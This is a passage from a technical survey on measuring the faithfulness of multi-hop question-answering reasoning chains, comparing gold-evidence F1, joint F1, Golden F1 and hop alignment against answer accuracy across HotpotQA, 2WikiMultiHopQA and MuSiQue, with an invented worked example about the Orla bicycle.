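# Measuring the faithfulness of multi-hop reasoning chains: evidence, alignment and redundancy scores compared with answer accuracy

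## Multi-hop questions, evidence chains and three meanings of "faithful"

A reader can answer a multi-hop question only by combining facts from several passages of text. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of asking when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. The reader must first find out that the singer is Thom Yorke, then look up his birthday. Researchers use such questions to test whether language models can combine evidence, and they usually score a model by comparing its final answer with a reference answer. This score does not show how the model reached its answer. A model may remember a correct answer from training, follow a surface cue in the text, or make two errors that cancel out. Other measures therefore examine the evidence the model found, the steps it wrote down, and whether the answer depended on either. Researchers often call what these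 measures assess "faithfulness", but they use the word in at least three ways.

### Retrieval-augmented generation and hops

Most systems that answer questions from documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design under that name. A retriever searches a text collection for passages that match the question. A generator, which is a language model, reads the question and those passages and writes the answer. The paper's collection was Wikipedia, cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words.

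Such a system can draw on both the text collection and parametric knowledge, meaning whatever the generator retained from training. On Natural Questions, a set of real user questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. Some of those passages may have held clues, so memory may not explain every case. Still, a correct answer from a RAG system does not prove that the answer came from the retrieved text.

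*MultiHop-RAG* (Tang and Yang, 2024) describes the standard pipeline, in which an embedding model turns every chunk into a vector and the system fetches the chunks closest to the question. A single search can easily miss some of the evidence for a multi-hop question, because the question may not name the person or thing that the decisive passage is about. Many newer systems search repeatedly. The model writes a reasoning step, issues a query, reads the results and continues until it answers. Its trace is the record of the searches, retrieved passages, reasoning steps and final answer.

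As an invented example, suppose that five passages bear on the question "In which country was the founder of the firm that makes the Orla bicycle born?"

- A: Velden Works makes the Orla.
- B: Ida Marsh founded Velden Works.
- C: Marsh was born in Norway.
- D: Velden Works has a factory in Norway.
- E: A history of the Orla.

The answer is Norway, and reaching it takes three hops. In each hop, the reader takes one fact from one passage and uses it in the next hop or to answer the question. Passage A identifies the firm, B its founder, and C the founder's country of birth. The sequence A, B, C is the gold chain, the reference sequence of hops that a dataset's authors attach to a question, and the three passages are its gold evidence. Velden Works and Ida Marsh are bridge entities, which don't appear in the question but which the reader needs to get from one passage to the next. Passages D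 and E are distractors, close to the topic but unnecessary. D is more likely to mislead than E because it connects Norway with a fact that doesn't support the answer.

Tang and Yang use "bridge entity" more loosely, for any entity that several pieces of evidence share. In one of their examples it is the Federal Reserve, which already appears in the question. The narrower sense, an entity the reader has to discover, is the one that matters for chains.

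*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives the more general definition. It represents a question as a directed graph without loops, where each node is a hop and an arrow between two hops means that the later one relies critically on the output of the earlier one. The Orla question is a straight line of three nodes. Other questions branch, with two independent facts feeding a third. Comparison questions ("who was born first?") branch this way and are common. When Yang and colleagues sorted 100 HotpotQA questions by hand, 42% required finding a bridge entity first, 27% compared two entities, and 15% asked for something that met several conditions at once. About 6% needed only one of the two paragraphs, even though the collection procedure had asked for questions that use both.

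Whether a question needs all its hops also depends on the distractors around it. Trivedi and colleagues discuss a HotpotQA question that asks which satirical novel the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known for. The intended route first identifies the author as Kurt Vonnegut. But the supplied text mentions only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can pick out the title without identifying who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A shortcut is a route like this one, which reaches the correct answer while skipping a hop of the gold chain.

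Trivedi and colleagues use arithmetic to show why accuracy can reward shortcuts. Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability *p*, independently, and can guess the last hop without the earlier ones with probability *r*. If it works through a chain of *k* hops, it succeeds with probability at most *p* to the power *k*. If it guesses the last hop, it succeeds with probability up to *r*, however long the chain is. With *p* at 0.9, it works through a three-hop chain correctly at most 73% of the time, so if *r* is 0.8, a model that skips the first two hops scores higher than one that works through all three. Trivedi and colleagues instead want models to use "connected reasoning", in which no hop should be answerable without the output of the hops before it.

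### Exact match and word-overlap F1

Two scores for the final answer go back to *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset of more than 100,000 questions. Exact match gives 1 if the model's answer is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise, after both have lost their punctuation and articles. Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. It treats the two answers as unordered bags of words:

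F1 = 2 × (number of shared words) ÷ (words in the model's answer + words in the reference answer)

If the predicted answer is "Barack Obama" and the reference is "President Barack Obama", precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/3, so F1 is 0.8, while exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the highest score counts. The dataset's score is the average over all questions. *Multi-hop Reasoning via Early Knowledge Alignment* (2025) uses the same two formulas for current search models, with normalization that typically also lowercases the text.

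Human answers in the *SQuAD* study scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. They lost points mostly by including or leaving out inessential words. F1 reduces this problem but can score a wrong answer above a correct one. If the reference is "Norway", the correct answer "born in Norway" earns 0.5, and the wrong answer "not Norway" earns 0.67. Many evaluations now use a judge model, a language model that decides whether two answers mean the same thing. Answer accuracy can refer to any of these three methods. All of them score only the final answer, so none can distinguish a model that followed the chain from one that guessed.

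### What HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue annotate

To score anything besides the answer, an evaluator needs a record of the information the model should have used. Most of these records come from three datasets, which differ in how much of the chain they include.

For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked them to write a question that needed both and mark the sentences that determine the answer. They collected 112,779 questions. In the standard setting, a model receives the two gold paragraphs shuffled among eight distractors, which a word-matching search retrieves using the question. In the harder "full wiki" setting, the model has to find the paragraphs itself among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

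The marked sentences, called supporting facts, are unordered. For example, one question asks for the former band of a musician who died just before his group's album came out. Workers marked five sentences across two paragraphs, but the annotation doesn't show which sentence comes first or which follows from another. Marking also involves judgement, and crowd workers agreed less about supporting facts than about answers.

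Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, argue that choosing supporting sentences is a yes-or-no classification of each sentence and cannot test inference. Their dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, keeps the supporting sentences and adds fact triples of the form (subject, property, object), drawn from the Wikidata knowledge base. For example, the question of who was the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter has two triples, which state that the 7th Earl's father was the 6th Earl and that the 6th Earl's father was the 5th. The object of one triple is the subject of the next, so the order is recoverable.

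The 192,606 questions were generated from templates. For questions with a bridge entity, Ho and colleagues checked that the first paragraph mentions the bridge and doesn't contain the final answer. Some questions combine two relations into one, such as two "father" relations into "paternal grandfather", and *ConRAG* (2026) points out that such a question gives no hint of the bridge, the intermediate person. The distractors are somewhat harder than HotpotQA's because Ho and colleagues used the entity types of the gold paragraphs to select them.

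Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue from the bottom up, taking single-hop questions from five existing datasets and joining two whenever the answer to one was a named entity that appeared in the other. They then masked that entity in the second question and dropped the pair if trained models could still answer it, since answering it did not depend on the first question. Human workers wrote the surviving combinations as about 25,000 natural questions of two to four hops. For example, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" breaks down into three sub-questions, whose answers are Belfast, Northern Ireland and the pound sterling. Every question comes with its sub-questions, their answers and a context of 20 paragraphs, including one supporting paragraph for each sub-question. The distractors are paragraphs that serve as gold evidence for other single-hop questions, retrieved using the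 sub-questions with the intermediate answers removed.

The original filter kept only 26.5% of the follow-on questions, but it didn't catch everything. When Trivedi and colleagues applied the same procedure to the finished validation set, with models trained on the final data, 79.0% passed, so models from 2021 could still answer about a fifth of the questions without the hop before them.

The Orla question shows how the formats differ. Only MuSiQue would contain a three-hop question like this one, because HotpotQA's questions have two hops and 2WikiMultiHopQA's have two or four. Each format can still describe it.

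| Dataset | Annotation for the Orla question | Order of the hops | Intermediate answers | Paragraphs in the supplied context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | The sentences in A, B and C that carry the needed facts | None | None | 10 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | (Orla, manufacturer, Velden Works); (Velden Works, founded by, Ida Marsh); (Ida Marsh, country of birth, Norway); and the supporting sentences | Implied by the triples | Velden Works, Ida Marsh, as parts of triples | 10 |
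| MuSiQue | "Who makes the Orla?"; "Who founded Velden Works?"; "In which country was Ida Marsh born?"; and the paragraphs A, B and C | Explicit graph | Velden Works, Ida Marsh | 20 |

With only a set of sentences as the reference, an evaluator can check whether a model found the right text but cannot match the model's steps one by one to reference hops. HotpotQA has no sub-questions or intermediate answers, so Trivedi and colleagues could not train their own step-by-step model on it.

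### Three runs on the Orla question

Suppose that three models attempt the Orla question, each in a way that answer accuracy describes badly.

Run 1 retrieves A, then D, then A again. Its written steps repeat what it read: Velden Works makes the Orla, Velden Works has a factory in Norway, Velden Works makes the Orla. It answers "Norway". The model never looks for a founder or a birthplace. It uses the firm in place of its founder and the factory's location in place of the founder's country of birth, so its answer is correct only by coincidence.

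Run 2 retrieves A, B, C and E. It correctly writes that Marsh was born in Norway, which is the fact the question asks for, but then answers "Sweden". Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, report a real case of the same kind. The model Qwen3-8B was asked which of two films had the director who was born first. It correctly wrote that the director of *Moonstruck* was born in 1926 and the director of *Please Give* in 1960. It also wrote that the first was born before the second, but submitted *Please Give* as its answer.

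In run 3, the model is given passages A, B and C instead of searching for them, along with filler text that names no country. It writes out the gold chain in order and answers "Norway". The trace looks correct, but the model still answers "Norway" when an evaluator deletes passage A and asks again, and again when the evaluator restores A and deletes B. Without B, nothing in the text connects Velden Works to Ida Marsh, so the remaining passages don't support the answer.

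Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, describe this situation as a gap between conceptual and behavioral necessity. A passage is conceptually necessary if deleting it leaves no sufficient path to the answer in the remaining text. It is behaviorally necessary for a given model if that model answers correctly with the passage and fails without it. B is conceptually necessary to the Orla question, but it was not behaviorally necessary for run 3's model. Tao and colleagues found that current models keep most of their correct answers after such deletions on all three datasets. They list three ways around a gold chain: recalling the answer, using evidence that the annotators did not mark, and exploiting a surface cue. Run 3 has an obvious possible cue, since C is the only passage that names a country. But recalling the answer would produce the same behavior, and deleting A or B cannot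 separate the two explanations.

### Three meanings of "faithful"

All three runs raise doubts about faithfulness, but not the same doubt, and part of the difficulty lies in the word.

In much of the RAG literature, "faithful" means that the evidence supports what the model wrote. The best-known example is RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating RAG systems. *Ragas* (Es, James et al., 2023) defines an answer as faithful to the retrieved context if its claims can be inferred from that context. One call to a language model splits the answer into short statements, and a second checks whether the context supports each one. The score is the fraction of statements that are supported. The procedure needs no gold chain or reference answer, which explains much of its appeal.

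In a test on 50 Wikipedia pages, this score agreed with human annotators on which of two answers was more faithful in 95% of comparisons, against 72% when ChatGPT rated faithfulness from 0 to 10. The comparisons were fairly easy, because ChatGPT had written one answer in each pair with access to the page and the other without it. The annotators were judging whether the page supported the answer, which is also what the score measures. An answer that a model recalls from memory therefore gets a full RAGAS score if the retrieved text happens to support it.

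The same idea extends from answers to reasoning steps. Chu and colleagues call a trace locally sound when the evidence and the preceding steps support every substantive step. They class RAGAS as a check of evidence support. For chains of thought, they reserve the term "faithfulness" for whether a trace reflects how the model produced its answer.

In a second sense, a trace is faithful to the extent that it matches a reference chain. *MC-Search* (2026), a benchmark for models that search over text and images, uses "step-level retrieval fidelity" to mean the fraction of gold steps whose evidence the model's chain recovers. This is a form of hop alignment, which measures how well the steps of a trace match the hops of the gold chain one by one. Retrieved passages count only if they are part of the annotators' chain.

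The remaining meaning comes from research on explaining neural networks, and it concerns whether the stated steps and cited evidence actually produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they worry most about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive account of the reasons, and assumes that this account describes the model's real reasoning.

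Two of their rules for testing faithfulness apply directly to multi-hop evaluation. The first is that tests should not rely on human judgements of an explanation's quality, because people cannot see the process the explanation is meant to describe. The second is that tests should not rely on gold labels supplied by people, because these record what a model ought to do, and a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. Hop alignment compares a trace with the reasoning that annotators expected, so by the second rule it measures plausibility, not faithfulness. A high score is no evidence about what happened inside the model, though the comparison can still help an engineer find out which passage a system failed to fetch.

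Jacovi and Goldberg instead point to interventions, such as erasing the part of the input that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the prediction changes. They consider erasure an imperfect test. It assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently, but this assumption fails when two passages contain the same fact, because a model that used one can use the other when the first is erased. They also argue against classifying explanations as either faithful or unfaithful. Every explanation simplifies, so a strict test will reject nearly all of them, and it is more useful to measure how faithful they are.

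Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, apply this distinction to RAG, where they find that earlier work used the terms inconsistently. They call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, a property that some papers call answer faithfulness. A faithful citation must also refer to a retrieved document that causally influenced the statement. Suppose that a model answers "Berlin" to a question about the capital of Germany and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have generated the answer from what it learned in training and then searched for a document that supported it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from the text which one occurred.

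They test for this difference by altering the documents. They had Command R+, a model that Cohere trained for RAG, answer questions with citations. They then took short phrases that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended them to other documents where they made no sense. The model cited the altered document for the phrase in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, and in 57% when it was one the model had earlier rated relevant but not cited. This is good evidence that the model sometimes attaches citations by matching words. It does not mean that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful, because the figure comes from a single model and from the kind of altered document most likely to draw a false citation.

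Both main senses remain in use. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the traditional meaning in text generation as whether the input supports the output. For reasoning models, it adopts the other sense, whether an explanation reflects the process behind the prediction. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) extends the word to single turns of a search agent. A query is faithful if it follows from a gap in the preceding thought, and a thought is faithful if it validly uses the information just received.

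### Why none of the meanings implies another

If support, hop alignment and dependence usually went together, the loose vocabulary would do little harm. The Orla runs show how easily they separate.

Run 1 has support without hop alignment. Passages A and D support every step it wrote, though not its answer, since neither mentions a founder's birthplace. Two of the three gold hops are missing. A model could also have hop alignment without full support. If it retrieved only passage A and wrote the rest of the gold chain from memory, every step would match the reference, but the retrieved text would support only one of them.

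Run 3 has support and hop alignment but lacks dependence. Its steps are correct, the passages support them, and they follow the gold chain in order, but the answer stays the same when two of the three hops are removed. RAGAS would count every statement as supported and give the trace a perfect faithfulness score, but Jacovi and Goldberg would have grounds to call it unfaithful.

A model's answer can depend on the evidence even when its written reasoning includes a step that the text does not support and that matches no hop in the gold chain. Suppose a model reads passages A, B and C and writes that Ida Marsh is the chief designer of Velden Works, that she was born in Norway, and that the answer is therefore Norway. Passage B describes her as the founder, so the first step is false, and it corresponds to no hop in the gold chain. Yet the model may have needed B to arrive at Marsh. If deleting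 any one of the three passages makes the model lose the answer, its answer depends on all the gold evidence despite the false step.

Run 2 fits this scheme less well. The evidence supports its statement about Marsh, which is the last hop of the gold chain, but its answer contradicts that statement. This strongly suggests that the written reasoning did not determine the answer. However, the usual kind of deletion test doesn't apply here, because it checks whether a correct answer disappears, and run 2's answer is already wrong.

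## Gold-evidence F1 and what it leaves out

The simplest way to score a chain separately from its answer is to compare the evidence a model used with the gold evidence. The calculation is the same as for word-overlap F1, with passages, sentences or facts in place of words:

- Precision = gold passages the model used ÷ all passages it used
- Recall = gold passages the model used ÷ all gold passages
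- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision falls when a model retrieves material it did not need, and recall falls when it misses material it needed. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which lies closer to the lower value. A model that retrieves half the text collection therefore has a low F1 even if its recall is perfect.

In the Orla example, run 1's evidence, counted as a set, is A and D. Only A is among the three gold passages, so F1 is 0.40. Run 2 retrieved all three gold passages and one distractor, so its F1 is 0.86. Run 3's model did not search, so only the passages behind its written steps can count. These are A, B and C, so F1 is 1.0.

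| Run | Evidence | Precision | Recall | Gold-evidence F1 | Answer exact match | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, D | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | A, B, C, E | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

Unlike exact match, gold-evidence F1 distinguishes run 1 from run 3, and it reflects that run 2 found everything it needed. But run 3 gets a perfect score even though that model's answer did not depend on A or B.

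A set also has no order and no duplicates, so Run 1's second retrieval of A does not lower its score. A model that reached C first by guessing and fetched A and B afterwards would score 1.0, the same as one that followed the chain. The score does not measure whether the model chose each passage because of the one before it.

### HotpotQA's joint score

The last column of the table uses a formula that Yang and colleagues introduced with HotpotQA to reward systems that get both the answer and the evidence right. For each question, the formula multiplies answer precision by evidence precision, does the same for recall, and computes F1 from the two products. Joint exact match is 1 only if the answer and the evidence set are both exactly right.

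Joint F1 is calculated from joint precision and joint recall, so it can differ from the product of the answer and evidence F1 scores. Suppose a model selected the same evidence as run 2 and answered "born in Norway". Its answer precision is 1/3 and its answer recall is 1, so joint precision is 1/4, joint recall is 1, and joint F1 is 0.40. The product of the two F1 scores is 0.43. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Compiled Memory*, describe their joint F1 as the product, so a difference of a point or two between their figures and other HotpotQA results may not reflect a difference in performance.

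People do not reach 100 on the joint score either. Yang and colleagues compared the original crowd workers with new ones on 1,000 questions. The original workers scored 91.4 on answer F1 and 82.6 on joint F1, and matched a reference exactly on both parts only 52.3% of the time.

A joint score is convenient for ranking systems but poor for diagnosing them. Run 2 scored 0 even though its search was nearly perfect. The formula also doesn't measure whether the answer matches the cited evidence. *F1 is Not Enough!* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) describes a model that answered a HotpotQA question correctly and earned an evidence F1 of 0.5 for citing one of the two gold sentences. The missing sentence contained the answer, so a user could not have checked the answer from the citation. Conversely, a model that answers wrongly and cites exactly the text that led to the error gets no credit, though that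 citation would help a user spot the mistake.

Schuff and colleagues changed a HotpotQA model so that it could answer only from the sentences it had selected, and added a training penalty for mismatched answers and explanations. The share of answers located outside the selected sentences fell from 11.6% to 1.0%, but joint F1 also fell, from 52.5 to 49.0. In a user study, their models made people better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, so a developer choosing by joint F1 would have picked the model that helped users less.

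### Passages retrieved, passages cited and facts stated

A gold-evidence score also depends on what the evaluator counts as the model's evidence, which can be the passages the system retrieved, the passages the model cited, or the facts the model stated.

Retrieved passages are the easiest evidence to collect because the search log lists them, but a model may ignore them. In *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents*, Murphy, Rizvi and colleagues (2025) tested small models that alternate between reasoning and searching. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Llama-3-8B retrieved a document containing the correct answer for 83.8% of questions, but its answer F1 was only 54.6. The retrieval figure is inflated because almost a third of that dataset's answers are "yes" or "no", which can appear in a document by chance. It also ignores bridge passages, so Murphy and colleagues separately compare all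 the retrieved paragraphs with the gold ones.

The opposite gap also occurs. When the same model received a single passage per HotpotQA question, that passage contained the answer for 27.8% of questions, but answer F1 was higher, at 39.5. With no passage, F1 was still 28.9, which again suggests the model was relying on memory or guessing.

One of their experiments changed how a model used its evidence while leaving the evidence almost the same. It used context-aware decoding, which compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without the retrieved text and favors words that the text makes more likely. With this method, Qwen2-7B's answer F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA rose from 43.1 to 51.8. The share of questions with the answer in a retrieved document rose only from 66.4% to 66.8%, so a retrieval score would not have shown the improvement. Some of the gain may come from formatting, since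 the method also helped the model complete its traces in the required form.

Citations are closer to a statement of what the model relied on, but a model can learn to cite evidence it didn't use. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection*, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 80,000 synthetic multi-hop questions about legal contracts, with answers that cite numbered pieces of evidence. They measured evidence-identifier recall, the fraction of gold identifiers that appear in the model's response.

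Training raised answer F1 from 21.7 to 38.6 and the share of responses with at least one identifier from 54% to 89%, but recall of the correct identifiers fell from 2.7% to 2.3%. Low recall was to be expected, because the identifiers were serial numbers from contracts the model had never seen, and it had no contract text in front of it. When Chen and colleagues added retrieved contract text to the prompt, the share of responses with any identifier fell to about 8%. If the model had been using citations to point to evidence, the added text should have helped. They conclude that the model had learned to put identifiers at the end of an answer as a matter of format. They also warn that even high identifier recall does not show whether the cited text supports the answer.

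Fact triples avoid part of this problem because they record what the model claims. The model that read A, B and C but called Ida Marsh the chief designer of Velden Works scores 1.0 on passages. It stated two facts, and only Marsh's birth in Norway is a gold triple, so its F1 over triples is 0.40. Identifier recall would not detect the error if the model cited the right passages.

Ho and colleagues scored a baseline model on all three kinds of output in 2WikiMultiHopQA, and extended the joint score by multiplying in the precision and recall of the triples. On the test set, the model's F1 was 43.9 for answers, 65.3 for supporting sentences, 14.9 for triples and 5.4 for the joint score.

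The gaps between scores are even larger within individual question types. On questions that compress two relations into one, such as "paternal grandfather", answer F1 was 62.6 and triple F1 was 2.9. On questions that compare, for example, the directors of two films, the model scored 89.2 on supporting sentences and 20.5 on answers, so finding the right sentences was clearly not enough to answer them. The low triple scores are harder to interpret because the model produced triples with a separate added component, which may have been weak.

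Triples have their own annotation problems. Three graduate students annotated each of 100 test questions, and even the best averaged only 78.8 for triples, against 93.8 for sentences. Ho and colleagues suspect that the students often used a different name for the same person. In a separate check of 100 training questions, they found eight in which the text did not support the triple. For instance, one triple lists Rakel Dink as the wife of Hrant Dink, but the marked sentence identifies her only as the head of the Hrant Dink Foundation, so a model that reads the sentence correctly loses points.

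### Recent evidence scores beside answer scores

On HotpotQA, newer models have improved much more at answering than at picking the annotated sentences. The table compares two models trained on the dataset with two general-purpose models that Rhodes and Kang prompted. *Select, Answer and Explain* (2019) lists the scores of the trained models, and the weaker of these is Yang and colleagues' own baseline. Each model received ten paragraphs, two of them gold.

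| Model | Answer F1 | Supporting-fact F1 | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA baseline (trained, 2018) | 58.3 | 66.7 | 40.9 |
| QFE (trained, 2019) | 68.7 | 84.7 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 78.1 | 60.0 | 48.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (prompted) | 81.7 | 63.1 | 52.6 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat QFE by 13 points on answers but lost to it by more than 21 on supporting facts. The samples differ, and the joint formula may too, but the reversal is too large for those differences to explain. QFE is a 2019 network and is unlikely to have understood the passages better. It more likely learned the annotators' habits from some 90,000 training questions, while the prompted models had to guess them.

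HotpotQA's supporting facts follow fairly regular patterns. *A Simple Approach to Jointly Rank Passages and Select Relevant Sentences* (2021) reports that 70.4% of the training questions have exactly two supporting facts, and that 60.0% of the supporting facts are the first sentence of their passage. A system that found the right passages and always chose the first sentence would recover 60% of the supporting facts without reading the other sentences.

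Rhodes and Kang's main experiment supports the same conclusion. Their system rewrote GPT-4o's instructions using lessons from its past errors, including advice on which sentences to cite. Supporting-fact F1 rose by 3.2 points and answer F1 by 1.2. With the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 2.4 points on supporting facts and a statistically insignificant 0.3 on answers. The new instructions were also longer, and Rhodes and Kang did not test whether length alone helped. Still, a model's supporting-fact score can evidently rise while its answer score hardly changes. Scoring whole passages instead of sentences should reduce the effect of annotators' habits, but it would not check which part of the passage the model used.

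### Golden F1

*MC-Search*, the text-and-image benchmark, reports Golden F1, which is easy to confuse with gold-evidence F1. Golden F1 is the ordinary word-overlap F1 of the model's answer, not of its evidence, when the evaluator supplies the gold chain and the gold evidence. *MC-Search* treats it as an upper bound on what the model could achieve with perfect searching.

On questions whose chain starts from an image, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.6 when it did its own searching and 69.8 when given the gold chain and evidence. GPT-4o mini scored 36.5 and 68.3. The two models were almost equally good at answering from the right material, so most of the difference between their scores when searching came from how well they found it.

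The gap between Golden F1 and ordinary answer F1 measures how much planning and search errors lower the score. These errors include asking the wrong sub-question, failing to find a passage, stopping too early, and being distracted by other search results. The gap reflects more than retrieval, because a model given the gold chain also doesn't have to work out the sub-questions. The difference between Golden F1 and 100 comes from mistakes in reading and combining the evidence, and from correct answers phrased differently from the reference.

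Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on text-only chains show why the gap between Golden F1 and ordinary F1 should not be treated as a retrieval score. Claude had a higher Golden F1 than Gemini 2.5 Pro (66.4 against 62.4) but a lower ordinary F1 (27.4 against 34.5), even though it recovered the evidence for more of the gold steps (29.6% against 21.6%). Its chains differed from the gold length by 3.1 steps on average, compared with 1.1 for Gemini, so trouble deciding when to search and when to stop may have lowered its ordinary F1 more than missing passages did.

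Yang and colleagues ran an early version of this comparison in 2018, though they had no reasoning chain to give the model. Their baseline's answer F1 was 34.4 when it had to search Wikipedia, 58.3 with the gold paragraphs among eight distractors, 63.6 with the gold paragraphs alone, and 67.0 with only the supporting sentences. Having to search lowered F1 far more than the distractors or the non-supporting sentences did. Even with only the supporting sentences, the model fell 33 points short of a perfect score.

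MC-Search also measures answer F1 with retrieval switched off, as a lower reference point. On chains that begin with text and later need an image, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 15.4 without retrieval, 45.3 with it, and 55.9 with the gold material.

Golden F1 has the same weaknesses as answer scoring. The model in Run 1 got the right answer from the wrong passages. If it also answered "Norway" when given the gold chain, the gap would be zero, which would suggest that its search was flawless. The model in Run 3 has already received the gold passages and answered correctly, so a Golden F1 test would add no new information about it.

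### Evidence that the annotators did not mark

Gold-evidence F1 counts any passage outside the gold set as an error, even if it is valid evidence. Suppose the text collection also contained passage F, a newspaper profile that names Ida Marsh as the founder of Velden Works. A model that used A, F and C would have a complete and correct chain but would score 0.67 because F is not in the gold set.

*Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in RAG Systems* (Brehme, Ströhle and Breu, 2026) traces this problem to how people build datasets. Annotators usually start from a few documents, write a question about them and mark those documents as relevant. Nobody checks whether other documents are relevant too. The labels can also go out of date when a developer splits the collection into different chunks, since the marked segments may no longer match the ones the system retrieves. An incomplete gold set does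 more damage when developers train a model by rewarding it for citing gold passages, because the model then learns to avoid good evidence that nobody labelled.

One remedy is to make sure that the gold evidence is unique. MC-Search used Gemini 2.5 Flash to find and filter out cases where an unused text or image could answer one of a question's sub-questions by itself. This makes a low evidence score much easier to trust. But the check covered only material in the same topic cluster, while the full collection holds about 784,000 documents and 390,000 images. It also looked for single items, so it could miss two passages that jointly replace a gold one. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also checking questions it had written itself.

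Filtering is less practical for company or legal archives, where many documents repeat the same facts. *RARE*, a framework for building retrieval benchmarks from such collections, splits documents into atomic facts and tracks which documents share them. An evaluator can then give credit for a fact wherever the system found it. In the Orla example, F and B would count as the same evidence. *RARE* still reports that these collections are much harder to search than general Wikipedia text. On four-hop questions, a strong retriever scored 66.4% for perfect recall in its first ten results on Wikipedia, but between 5.0% and 27.9% on financial, legal and patent documents. Most retrieval failures in such archives therefore remain even after allowing for duplicates.

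### Passages that look irrelevant on their own

An evaluator can also use a judge model, instead of gold labels, to decide whether each retrieved passage is relevant. This would count passage F as relevant, but it can miss bridge passages. Passage B names the firm's founder but mentions neither the Orla nor Norway, so a judge model given only the question and B may mark B irrelevant.

Brehme and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 600 relevant and 600 irrelevant passages from each dataset, using multi-hop questions with exactly two relevant passages, and compared three ways of judging them:

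- Indirect: the model tries to answer the question from the passage alone, and the passage counts as relevant if the answer is correct.
- Direct: the model sees the question, the correct answer and the passage, and decides whether the passage is relevant.
- Context-Aware Retriever Evaluation (CARE): the model also sees the full list of retrieved passages.

With GPT-4.1 as the judge, recall of the relevant HotpotQA passages was 32% for the indirect method, 54% for the direct method and 76% for CARE. Precision was between 84% and 90% for all three, so the weaker methods mostly failed by rejecting passages that the question needed. The indirect method did worst on comparison questions, as one would expect, because neither passage can settle a comparison alone. On MuSiQue, CARE's recall was 52%, compared with 41% for the direct method, but the judge still missed nearly half of the relevant passages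 even when given the full context.

CARE's advantage depends on the question and the judge. On single-hop questions from SQuAD 2.0, the direct method did better, with an F1 of 0.82 against 0.74. The small model Llama 3.1 8B accepted too many passages when it saw the whole list. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step lowered CARE's F1 from 0.81 to 0.72, mostly because the model failed to use the passages it had been given. This last result may not hold for the much stronger reasoning models released since.

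Other researchers give the judge only the part of the chain that comes before the passage. *PC-SubMax* (2026), a method for shortening prompts, computes how much a passage gains in relevance from the earlier evidence:

gain = relevance(passage, question + earlier evidence) − relevance(passage, question)

Passage B should become much more relevant once passage A has established that Velden Works makes the Orla. *Modeling Contextual Passage Utility for Multihop Question Answering* (2025) applies the same idea to training data. It uses the reasoning traces of OpenAI's o1 to work out the order in which passages become useful, and GPT-4o to rate each passage from 1 to 5.

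*BridgeRAG* (2026) describes a retrieval system that gives its judge the bridge passage and bridge entity along with the question. This extra information improved results on 2WikiMultiHopQA questions that combine a bridge with a comparison (p < 0.001), but its effect on MuSiQue as a whole was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

Context can also make a distractor look better. Passage D, about Velden Works' factory in Norway, seems more relevant once the judge knows that the firm makes the Orla, and even more so if the judge has been told that the answer is "Norway". To reject D, the judge has to notice that the question asks where the founder was born, not where the factory is, a distinction that run 1's model failed to make. We can't tell from Brehme and colleagues' results how often judges make this mistake on real collections, because they scored the judges against the datasets'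 own labels, so a judge that correctly accepted an unmarked passage would have been marked wrong.

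## Hop alignment with a reference chain

Hop alignment measures how many hops of the gold chain a trace carried out. It treats the trace as a series of steps, whereas gold-evidence F1 treats it as a set of passages. After splitting the trace into steps, an evaluator decides what makes a step match a hop. Some scorers compare the passages and others compare the sub-questions or their answers, so the same trace can get very different scores.

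### Cutting a trace into steps

Traces from search agents are fairly easy to split into steps because each search marks a boundary. *StepGap* (2026), a method for checking reasoning traces, defines a step as having up to four parts: the text a model writes before acting, its search query, the evidence the query returns, and a final answer. A step with a query but no answer is an inference step, and a step with an answer is a conclusion step. Run 1 therefore has three inference steps, which retrieve A, D and A again, and a conclusion step that answers "Norway". Only the inference steps can match gold hops.

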